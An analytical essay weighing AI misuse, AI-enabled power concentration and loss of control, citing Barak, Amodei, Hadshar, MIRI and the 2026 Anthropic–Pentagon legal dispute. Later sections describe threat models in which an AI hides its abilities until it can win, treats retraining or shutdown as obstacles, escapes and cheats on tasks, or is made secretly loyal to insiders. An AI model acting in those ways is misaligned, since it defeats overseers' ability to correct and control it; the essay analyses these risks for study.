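The premise is weaker for the worst cases. An AI that could guide a beginner to a working biological weapon would have to plan over months, notice its own errors and recognise when the user had misunderstood. An AI that could design a new kind of pathogen would need the originality and strategic judgement that Anthropic found lacking in Mythos 5.1. A system with all those abilities would be much closer to AGI, so the safety community's worries about control would apply to it too. Misuse still becomes a danger sooner, because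 less capable AI can already speed up a trained person's work, but the gap is smaller for deadlier attacks.

### Materials, defences and open models

Barak's main objection to the biological case is that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Even with perfect instructions, the attacker has to get materials, make the weapon and distribute it, all without being caught. Barak accepts that this is less reassuring for biology than for nuclear weapons, because many potential attackers may be able to get what they need. Bioweapons are therefore the case where AI advice could matter most.

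Barak wants more obstacles to misuse outside the AI itself. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for suspicious requests. Governments can build systems that detect new viruses early, develop vaccines faster and stock better protective equipment, which would also help against natural pandemics. The COVID-19 pandemic showed that governments will take extreme measures such as stay-at-home orders. Barak is still unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology.

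Barak argues that refusals by AI models mainly "buy time". Open-weight models keep improving, so he expects that companies won't always be able to block access to dangerous advice. Someone who downloads such a model can retrain it to answer questions it used to refuse, and its developer can neither see this nor take the model back. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would risk a refusal from an American company's model but would hesitate if monitoring might expose the plot. That deterrent also fails with open-weight models, because the officer can run one on a private computer where the developer can't monitor its use.

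The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so defenders have some time to see what a closed model would do without its safeguards before an open model can do the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an arrangement that depends on this lead. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. If an open-weight model reached the level of Mythos 5, Anthropic's June judgement implies that well-resourced attackers could get significant help from it. Whether governments should restrict open-weight models is a separate dispute, but the delay that refusals create does little good unless somebody uses it to build the other defences.

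Barak also offers a more general reason for optimism. If more computing power makes AI more intelligent, and responsible people have far more of it than attackers do, the responsible people's AI should be able to anticipate most attacks. This argument seems more convincing for software than for disease. An AI can write a software fix and send it to millions of computers within hours, but people still have to test, manufacture and inject a vaccine while the virus spreads.

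### Who gains more in cybersecurity

The offence–defence balance is the relative difficulty of successful attack and successful defence. Barak thinks AI will probably end up tilting it towards defence in cybersecurity. He says software is insecure partly because companies earn more from adding features than from fixing bugs that harm other people. Many hospitals and city halls also can't afford staff to install updates and watch their networks, and employees fall for tricks such as a slightly misspelled web address.

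AI could also help defenders. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company can afford both new features and fixes. A small charity could have AI agents install its updates and watch for intruders day and night. In the longer term, AI could help prove mathematically that important programs do what they should. Attackers can trick AI agents as well as people, but Barak expects the two to make different mistakes, so a combination may be harder to fool than either alone. He concedes that attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders and gain from it in the short run.

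Grey and Segerie made the opposite case a year earlier. They argue that better defensive tools may not reach the organisations that need them in time, since many struggle with even basic security. An attacker also needs to find only one weakness among everything a defender has to protect. AI could complete an attack in minutes, before a person could respond. They conclude that AI may well shift the balance towards attackers.

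The "one weakness" argument is only partly right. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that attackers usually have to complete several steps after they get in, and defenders can catch them at each one. In a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. But a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it without breaking anything, which an attacker doesn't have to do.

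*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested this in live contests where AI agents attacked their opponents while defending identical systems. Neither side had a significant advantage when a defence counted as successful only if it fixed the flaw and kept the service running. This counts against the idea that AI inherently favours attackers. It is weaker evidence about a hospital with old computers and no security staff, because the contests gave both sides the same systems and the same quality of AI.

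*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is about such organisations. It starts from the finding that there are more software flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If labour limits attackers, cheap AI labour lets them reach victims they previously had no time for. Bengio and colleagues give another reason for delay. Defenders in critical industries need to know that an AI tool is reliable before they install it, and no standard methods exist for checking this, while attackers can use whatever works.

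The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast defenders will adopt AI. Barak is probably right about well-funded companies that can fix their software quickly, and Grey and Segerie are probably right about everyone else, at least for some years. Bengio and colleagues find that AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger without creating new ones. They can't tell how much it has increased the number of attacks, because defenders have also become better at detecting them.

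### A very large disaster or a permanent one

The case for ranking misuse first on severity depends almost entirely on biology, because a small group of hackers would find it hard to end civilisation even if attackers keep the advantage in cybersecurity. They could shut down power or hospital systems and cause many deaths, but people could eventually repair or replace the computers.

An engineered pandemic could kill more people than any war, but it would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. Some communities could isolate themselves, and the small group that released the virus would have little power to stop governments from responding. A virus can mutate, but it can't plan, work out where people are hiding, or sabotage a vaccine factory. A hostile AI more capable than people might do all three, which is why the safety community often treats loss of control as a more serious kind of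 disaster.

Small-group misuse might still do permanent damage in three ways. Attackers might release several pathogens at once, or one that AI had designed to defeat known treatments, though present models seem too weak to design one. A pandemic might kill so many essential workers that food and power supplies failed and society collapsed, and it might not recover. Or an attack might provoke governments into doing more damage than the attack itself, as in Barak's "hot mess".

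Suppose a catastrophe from misuse is ten times as likely as one from loss of control. If half of all loss-of-control catastrophes were permanent, misuse would carry the greater risk of permanent ruin only if more than 5% of misuse catastrophes were permanent. Nobody has good evidence for either share. A scientist who cares most about preventing millions of deaths in the next few years can put biological misuse first without knowing either share. But to put it first, one who cares most about humanity's long-term survival has to explain why humanity would never recover from a pandemic started by a few people.

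## The case for putting military use and power concentration first

People would probably rebuild after an engineered pandemic, but a dictatorship that used AI to defend itself might never fall. The case for putting concentrated power first builds on Barak's point that a government's staff can refuse its orders but obedient AI would not. Soldiers and workers can also refuse, but a ruler would no longer need their consent if AI could do their jobs.

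Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that people should probably worry substantially more about established actors using AI to seize power than about individuals using it to cause destruction. He worked on AI safety well before 2023, so this isn't only a newcomer's concern. Bengio went further in April 2026, saying that a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than accidental loss of control. But in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar counts the problem among the world's most pressing while noting that the organisation still puts AI takeover first.

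### How refusal limits power

A government that wants to round up its opponents needs analysts to identify them, officials to prepare the warrants, and police to make the arrests. Any of these people can stall, resign or warn the press. Amodei argues that needing their cooperation limits even today's autocracies, because many people won't do certain things to others.

Large projects need many people to cooperate. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon employs 1.5 million. The leaders of such organisations have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, which they wouldn't have to do with an AI workforce.

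Suppose, for illustration, that a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance that it stays secret rises to about 82%. This assumes that people decide independently, but real soldiers watch each other and try to end up on the winning side. A few visible refusals can therefore stop a coup, and a few early successes can lead everyone to comply. A commander with obedient AI troops would not face that uncertainty.

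AI won't remove every check on a ruler's power at once. A ruler who has automated the tax office but still needs human troops can lose the troops' support. AI will probably take over office work first, since that doesn't require a robot body. Barak gives the example on Windows on Theory of a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax officials that would pursue a government's opponents without leaking their orders or resigning.

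### A sudden seizure

Most countries' armed forces could overthrow their government if enough soldiers agreed to it. In an automated coup, one person or a small group would need control of enough military AI instead. Hadshar describes several ways to get it:

- *A flawed chain of command.* A government trains its military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law.
- *Secret loyalty.* An AI that company insiders have made secretly loyal to them helps to build later systems, which could inherit the loyalty and carry it into the army and the civil service.
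- *Hacking.* A country or company with far better cyber capabilities takes over many military systems at once, or disables them.

The force might not have to be large. In several past coups, a few battalions won because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. Hadshar notes that mature democracies almost never have coups. That is partly because their officers believe in civilian rule and power is spread over many offices. An AI army would share the officers' belief only if someone had trained it to, so the record is less reassuring than it looks.

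A coup in one country would also leave the plotters far from controlling the world. Hadshar accepts this and treats a coup as one possible step towards extreme concentration of power, or the last step if power is already very concentrated.

The scenarios in Hadshar's profile and *AI-enabled coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, assume that AI obeys the people who control it. They otherwise resemble the safety community's account of an AI takeover. Better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely, but it also makes AI a more dependable tool for a coup.

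### A lead from automated research

A company could also gain dangerous power without planning a coup. If its AI became as good at AI research as its scientists, the company could run huge numbers of copies to build a better AI, then use that AI to do the research even faster. Each round might widen its lead over competitors whose research still depended on people. Amodei wrote in 2026 that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

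Nobody knows how large such a lead would become. Hadshar accepts that the gains might fizzle out, letting a competitor a few months behind catch up. If the gains continue, the leader might have what she calls an overwhelming cognitive advantage. It could then have enough skilled AI labour to out-plan a whole country, persuade people to hand over power, or quickly build a secret army, though she concedes that this sounds like science fiction.

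The company that builds the leading AI might not keep it. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, distinguish gradual and rapid leads from an instantaneous lead, which someone gains by hacking an AI system, giving it a specific loyalty, or taking control of it by policy or force. A government could let a company do years of research and then take over the result by emergency order.

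### Slow economic concentration

Wealth could concentrate power without anyone breaking the law. If AI did most work, income would move from workers to the owners of the AI and the computers it ran on. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their people healthy and educated, because healthy, educated people do productive work, pay taxes and are less likely to rebel. Hadshar argues that this reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. Oil states are a partial precedent, since governments funded by oil have often had less need to answer to taxpayers.

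Amodei compares today's fortunes with that of John D. Rockefeller, the richest American industrialist of the late nineteenth century, whose wealth reached about 2% of the US economy. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks successful AI companies could create personal fortunes of several trillion dollars. But Rockefeller's wealth did not stop the Supreme Court from ordering the break-up of his oil company in 1911. Concentrated wealth becomes concentrated power only if its owners can prevent governments from taking such action against them.

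One country could also outgrow the rest. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world economy and grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. These growth rates are invented, and 30% is far beyond anything a large economy has sustained. The country would produce half the world's output within five years but would take about 24 years to reach 99%. Other countries would have much of that time to copy its technology or form alliances against it.

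Hadshar describes a fictional scenario in which AI companies gain power without a coup. In 2029, a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a secret council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's AI, predict economic collapse, and the president drops the plan. By 2035, Apex and the company it merged with control most of what people read and what officials hear, so almost nobody can see how much power the two have gained.

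A coup with tanks or drones around a parliament would be obvious, but people might have only hours to respond. Economic power could take years to concentrate, though there might never be a clear moment to resist. Hadshar worries most about the two together, because wealth can help someone prepare a coup and political control makes it easier to get rich.

### What could make the power last

Amodei describes how an AI could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in a public street without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and piece together each person's loyalties.

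Persuasion might leave the regime with fewer opponents to find. Amodei imagines an AI assistant that learns about someone over years and gradually shapes their opinions. The regime could use autonomous weapons against any opponents who remained. He imagines millions or even billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen.

The evidence is best for surveillance. China already uses AI to surveil people, including in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. For persuasion, Amodei cites people who have developed delusions or romantic attachments while using chatbots. Those cases show that some users are vulnerable, but not that a government could brainwash most of its population. Hadshar says it isn't yet clear how powerful AI persuasion will be. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but Amodei acknowledges that they are not yet fully autonomous.

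Past dictatorships had weaknesses that one run through AI might not. Strikes hurt a government only if it needs the strikers' work. A dictator eventually dies, but AI might go on enforcing the dictator's wishes indefinitely. Foreign rivals have brought down many regimes, and a single world power would have none. Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration requires this kind of entrenchment, so it excludes a group that used AI to dominate most of humanity but could still lose power.

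However, a regime that wanted to last for centuries would have to keep upgrading its AI, and every new version would have to stay loyal. One failure could end the regime or hand power to the AI. Anyone who expects a permanent dictatorship is therefore assuming that alignment, in the narrow sense, will work extremely well for a very long time. Expecting a dictatorship to last 50 years requires assuming much less, and such a regime could still do enormous harm. Hadshar mentions the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

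Hadshar also considers whether such a future might be tolerable. A ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents, and AI might create enough wealth for everyone to live well if the ruler allowed it. She doesn't find this very convincing, since someone willing to seize power may also be cruel. Still, the argument implies that anyone who considers dictatorship about as bad as extinction has to place a high value on people governing themselves.

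### War between states and force at home

Military AI could make war between states more likely, faster or more destructive. It could also give a government armed force it could use without anyone's consent.

Hinton worries that a state invading another country with robot soldiers would lose machines instead of citizens. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Amodei fears that AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. Barak writes in a Windows on Theory post that a nuclear power might feel pressure to use its weapons before an opponent's defences became too good. A government could act on that fear even if it was wrong about the technology. The resulting war could kill hundreds of millions of people without leaving anyone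 in control of the world.

Speed adds to the danger. If one side lets its weapons fire without human approval, the other side loses time whenever it waits for approval. Both then have a reason to take people out of the decision to fire, even if both would prefer to keep them in.

The domestic danger comes from how few people an automated army needs. Amodei says his main fear is too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to operate a drone army alone. The usual proposal for autonomous weapons is that a human must approve each attack. This might prevent some mistakes and slow a war down, but one loyal officer could approve thousands of strikes, so it would not restore the protection that comes from needing thousands of soldiers to agree. Restoring it would also require giving people outside the ruler's control the power to stop an attack, and Amodei suggests giving other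 branches of government a role.

He thinks democracies need military AI to resist authoritarian states. Drones, for example, have been essential to Ukraine's defence. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents. Anthropic sells AI to the American military, so it has a commercial interest in which military uses he accepts.

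### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That line became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. On 26 February, Amodei published *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where they helped with work such as intelligence analysis. The statement said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, but that the company would not allow the military to use its AI for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

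Anthropic opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, but objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that AI was not yet reliable enough. Improvements in AI could remove the reliability objection but not Amodei's fear that too few people would control such weapons, since a more reliable drone army would be more useful in a coup.

According to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the latest contract wording would let the military disregard the safeguards whenever it liked. The article suggested that the Pentagon and Anthropic might define "autonomous" and "surveillance" differently.

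On 4 March, the Department of War told Anthropic that it had designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the designation covered only customers' use of Claude in their defence contracts, and promised to challenge it in court. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

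More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of its lawsuit on 9 March. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) names Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among them. The passage that *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) quotes from the brief is about the harm to America's scientific and industrial competitiveness, which a scientist could sign without thinking concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI.

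Dean's earlier record is more direct evidence of his views on weapons. A former colleague writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Dean pledged in 2018 never to support the development or use of killer robots. The colleague, who persuaded Dean to sign the brief, also asked him to use his influence to stop Google from making its own military deal, but doubts that Dean used it.

The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Her ruling left the military free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic more widely for refusing, according to *The Pentagon can stop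 buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority, cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

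Katsas's worry is reasonable. A weapon that might refuse an order is harder to misuse in a coup but less dependable in a legitimate war, so refusal is hard to preserve in military AI. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. The dispute suggests that one company's refusal is a fragile safeguard, because the government can penalise that company and buy from another. It is weak evidence that the American government wants to turn AI on its own citizens, since any army would object to a supplier that could limit its operations.

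### Rivals, voters and disobedient AI

Amodei argues that competing powers could stop anyone from gaining too much control only if they had comparably powerful AI, which is why he worries about a runaway lead. He adds that a balance between states would not protect the people inside them. Several regimes could hold each other off while each repressed its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

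Competition is also weaker in hardware than in AI models. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But these companies depend on each other and answer to different governments. A would-be dictator would need to control several of them, or at least keep buying from them.

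Barak relies more on voters. He thinks they would not put up with a permanent underclass, because few politicians in either American party would defend the free market at any cost if AI caused widespread hardship. Hadshar adds that most powerful people would also lose out if a tiny group took over, so they have good reason to resist. This reasoning seems convincing against slow economic concentration, provided that people can still see what is happening and vote on it. It is weaker if AI changes the economy much faster than elections are held, and it offers little reassurance about a coup. Forecasters on the LEAP panel also thought that rapid AI progress would make some democratic backsliding among the largest economies more likely.

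Another objection is that nobody can hold power through AI they can't control. Hadshar allows that fear of misaligned AI might deter people from attempting a coup. A reader who replied to *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried one would have to trust the AI to seize power and would have few people left to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could easily keep the power for itself. The reader adds that if the AI handed power back, that would be evidence that alignment was working. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks AI will be both powerful and hard to align. But deterrence works only if the plotters recognise the danger, and ambitious people often misjudge how much control they have. AI that is reliable enough for one coup might also fail years later.

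### Oversight or good character

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused to help someone seize power illegitimately, one remedy is to build AI that refuses in their place. Anthropic has partly taken this approach. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing how it wants its model Claude to behave, which includes refusing to help with illegitimate seizures of power, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

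Barak praises that part of the constitution as thoughtful but, in his essay on Windows on Theory, says that relying on a model's character to prevent concentrated power is "doomed to fail". He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks were good for American civil liberties, yet he would not want an "AI Snowden" to decide which secrets to reveal, and he considers it undemocratic for companies to build one. He also doubts that an AI would know enough to make that decision, because a human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, while an AI in a classified facility may see only its current task. He expects strong pressure to supply the military with models that refuse less, because soldiers need equipment that behaves predictably.

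His objection to an AI Snowden doesn't really apply to Anthropic's approach. Refusing to take part in a coup requires much less independence than leaking documents to stop one, and the constitution generally prioritizes not undermining appropriate human oversight. His point about military models is stronger. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-use models, so a version built for the armed forces could follow different rules. The people who train a model can also change the character of every copy by retraining it, which would be easier than a general getting a thousand human officers to abandon their principles.

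Barak would rather use AI to strengthen oversight. An AI monitor can read every document, so officials couldn't hide wrongdoing in a large volume of paperwork. People could erase the monitor's memory after each inspection, making it safer to show it secrets that no human inspector may see. He wants government overseers, the press and ordinary citizens all to have strong AI.

This would probably work better than good character against gradual abuses, such as illegal surveillance or a secretly biased procurement system, because investigators would have time to find them and courts time to act. It would do less during a coup. A monitor can report that the president has given an illegal order, and a court can forbid anyone to carry it out, but somebody still has to obey the court, so if the army is made up of AI, the AI must be willing to disobey the president.

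Hadshar mentions a compromise: training AI to follow the law. This would require less moral judgement than Anthropic's approach and give soldiers more predictable rules, while still letting an AI refuse a plainly illegal order. But it would depend on the laws, which Barak says have not caught up with AI. If Amodei is right about American law, an AI could obey it and still transcribe every conversation on every public street and report who sounded disloyal.

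## The case for putting loss of control first

Court oversight, AI that follows the law and AI that refuses to join a coup all depend on people being able to make AI behave as they intend. If they can't, a dictator will be no more able to control it than a parliament. This is one reason much of the safety community puts loss of control ahead of misuse and concentrated power. The community also argues that a loss of control may be impossible to undo, that no institution has experience of an opponent more capable than people, and that too few researchers have worked on the problem. These arguments don't depend on one another.

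### Why the owner might not matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades. Their 2025 book, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, concludes that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that the result would be the same whether the builder was a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Most technologies give whoever builds them an advantage, but on this account a superintelligence would control its builders.

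The argument depends on AI improving well past human level, pursuing long-term goals, having the wrong ones, and being able to defeat anyone who resists. On improvement, MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of the board game Go and could outplay every human after three days. On goals, it cites the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. An AI that could finish a long and difficult project would need similar persistence. If its goal was wrong, people trying to retrain it or switch it off would be obstacles to that goal.

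The argument depends mostly on the premise about wrong goals. MIRI separates outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system at all. Developers can reward good behaviour but can't check what goal produces it. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, including junk food that harms them. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic obstacle. This matters for the ranking because, if MIRI is right, even a would-be dictator who has already chosen a goal has no reliable way to put it into the machine.

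MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. Few newly concerned scientists go that far, but Hinton accepts much of the reasoning. MIRI quotes him saying on television that people designed the learning algorithm but don't really understand how the resulting networks do what they do. It also quotes him saying in April 2024 that he thought the existential threat was more than 50%, though he usually gives 10% to 20%.

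Bengio disagrees mainly about goals, since his Scientist AI is supposed to have none of its own. MIRI would answer that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that companies want AI that can do it. That demand is hard to dispute now that customers pay for AI agents that do long tasks, but a safer design could still exist. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book considers its thesis unproven because the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

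### The period before control fails

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody could control the superhuman AI that Bengio fears a few people will use to rule. Even if they are right, there could be an earlier period when AI is weak enough for its owners to control but strong enough to let them dominate everyone else. That earlier period matters most to a scientist worried about dictatorship.

There are good reasons to expect AI to enable serious misuse before it can seize control on its own. A government that uses AI against its citizens already has money, police, prisons and legal authority. An AI acting alone would have to acquire all of these, or do without them, while people tried to stop it. Listening to phone calls and flying drones also takes much less ability than outwitting all of humanity. MIRI itself expects weaker AI to have an odd mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. A system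 that was brilliant at hacking but poor at long-term planning might be unable to run a conspiracy of its own, but it could give an ambitious general control of an enemy's weapons.

How long the period lasts is much less certain. MIRI expects AI to speed up its own development, which would make the period short. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one reader thought that three years of work with nearly human-level AI, before it became obviously superintelligent, would make an AI takeover much harder to predict and about three times less likely. Another saw a choice between improving humanity's chances during those three years and trying to bring about a pause, and doubted that anyone could be very confident about which would do more good. The threefold reduction is a guess, but it is reasonable to expect a longer period to lower the risk of takeover, because researchers could use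 it to study systems close to the dangerous kind. Politicians or executives could also use it to seize power.

A long period of apparent control could also mislead the people in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AI in future won't need humans. If one to five companies each ran a million copies of one to three leading models, he said, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody can yet choose what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment. *All Watched Over* (2026), on Barak's blog, asks who would rule Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. The essay treats concentrated power in either's hands as a possible "default path". For some years, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the company or the AI was in charge.

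How much it matters who owns AI therefore depends on how likely people are to lose control of it. The table below uses an invented 12% chance that someone will seize power over the whole world with AI. In the table, control of AI is equally likely to fail eventually whether or not that happens. A dictatorship lasts only if the dictator keeps control of the AI, so the chance of a lasting dictatorship is 12% multiplied by the chance that control holds.

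| Chance that control eventually fails | Chance of a lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 11.9% |

With MIRI's level of pessimism, loss of control is 75 times as likely as a lasting dictatorship. Dictatorship becomes the likelier of the two when the chance of losing control falls below about 11%. MIRI and Bengio could therefore agree about how many people would try to seize power and how often they would succeed, yet still rank the two risks differently. The table leaves out dictatorships that end when the dictator loses control of the AI. The chance of such a dictatorship is 10.8% in the first row, and people might live under it for decades before it ended.

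Who owns superintelligence can also matter because governments believe it does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) examine a race between states that expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and put their own survival first. They argue that the same assumptions that might persuade the United States to race also make the race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Such a war could start before anyone had built a superintelligence.

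### Whether anyone could recover

The argument from permanence is easier to accept because it doesn't require loss of control to be likely. It depends on the claims that nobody could reverse an AI takeover, that people would recover from most disasters they cause themselves, and that a permanent loss deserves much more weight than a recoverable one.

MIRI gives several reasons why people would not get a second chance. An AI could use the matter and energy in air, sunlight, water and food for almost any purpose. People would also be a threat to it, since they might build a rival AI with different goals. Even an AI that ignored people could make the Earth uninhabitable within months by building self-replicating machines that gave off waste and heat.

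Engineers also could not learn from the failure, as they normally do. MIRI compares testing a superintelligence to giving someone power in a board game to judge whether they would abuse high office. The player knows they are being watched, and even if they behave well, the real job offers temptations that the game did not.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a partial answer to MIRI's point. Researchers could study what had gone wrong because the escaped agents had not taken over anything that mattered to human survival. Developers therefore get some warnings before they face a system that could win a fight with them. But MIRI's point still applies to remedies, because a fix that stops today's agents from cheating has not been tried on such a system.

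Permanence is a strong reason to rank loss of control above an engineered pandemic, which would probably leave survivors, but a weaker reason to rank it above dictatorship. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts both extinction and a permanent dystopian society as existential catastrophes. If AI could also make a dictatorship permanent, the ranking depends on which outcome is more likely to be permanent and which would be worse.

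An AI takeover might not kill everyone, though most people would say extinction is worse than a human takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward kindness and honesty in AI and can watch it much more closely than society watches any person. The average AI may therefore behave better than the average person.

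The relevant comparison, however, is between an AI and a person who have actually seized power. If an AI took over, its training to accept human control would have failed, but the AI might still have learned other values its developers wanted. A person who took over would probably be unusually ruthless and might also be sadistic or vengeful, motives that Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have. He also expects the AI to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could follow an AI's advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

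Davidson concedes that this may rely too much on the friendly chatbots he knew when he wrote. Developers were likely to train later systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward completing them. Such a system might care about tidy code and steady progress, and use its power for something with almost no value to people. The agents that cheated in 2026 to complete their tasks make this concern more serious. MIRI believes that most goals a superintelligence could have are incompatible with human life, in which case more of what people value would survive even under a cruel dictator.

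*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most people are basically good when circumstances are good, and that someone with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have little reason to behave badly and might improve over time. The post puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1% to 10%. Anyone who believed this would have a strong reason to put loss of control first, because even highly concentrated human rule would usually turn out well. But nobody has ever held power that secure, so the estimate is a guess about human nature, and the record of rulers with less power gives it little support.

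### Familiar attackers and an unfamiliar one

Police forces, intelligence agencies and armies have long experience with human enemies. Human attackers quarrel, lose their nerve and make mistakes, and they are about as clever as the people pursuing them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to end the world. In 1995, it released a poison on the Tokyo subway that killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. The attack showed that some people want mass destruction but can fall far short of achieving it.

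No one has fought an opponent far more intelligent than people. At a minimum, MIRI imagines it as a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as people do, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that they couldn't invent things ten thousand times as fast, because experiments take time. But it expects them to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so that they need few physical tests. It also expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could win, and perhaps to prepare several takeover attempts at once, only one of which would have to succeed.

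The newly concerned scientists can reply that AI will make human attackers unlike those of the past. Societies have relied partly on a shortage of people with dangerous skills. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens, and fear that AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude. The laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear sign of this among novices, but it tested models that are now out of date. Societies are also less protected against tyranny than against terrorism, because a government that abuses its power may command the police that a terrorist has to evade.

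The contrast is also weaker if the AI is only somewhat capable. An escaped agent that was good at hacking and poor at most other things would behave much like a criminal gang, so existing institutions would know roughly what to do. Companies could block its accounts, patch the flaws it used and shut down the computers it rented. The argument is much stronger for an AI that can anticipate all these measures, so it depends on some of the same premises about superhuman ability as Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

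### How few people worked on it

The last argument is that an extra researcher does more good on a serious problem few people work on, because they are more likely to find something useful that nobody else would have found. For years, this was a good reason to work on loss of control, whatever its probability. Even at OpenAI, the alignment team that Sutskever and Leike launched in 2023 lasted only ten months. According to MIRI, the company disbanded it after many resignations, and researchers including Leike said it had received far too few resources.

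Neglect becomes a weaker reason to choose a field as more people join it. The leading AI companies now have alignment teams, but Hadshar knows of only a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who work on it full time. Someone who chose loss of control in 2015 because nobody else was working on it might choose power concentration today for the same reason.

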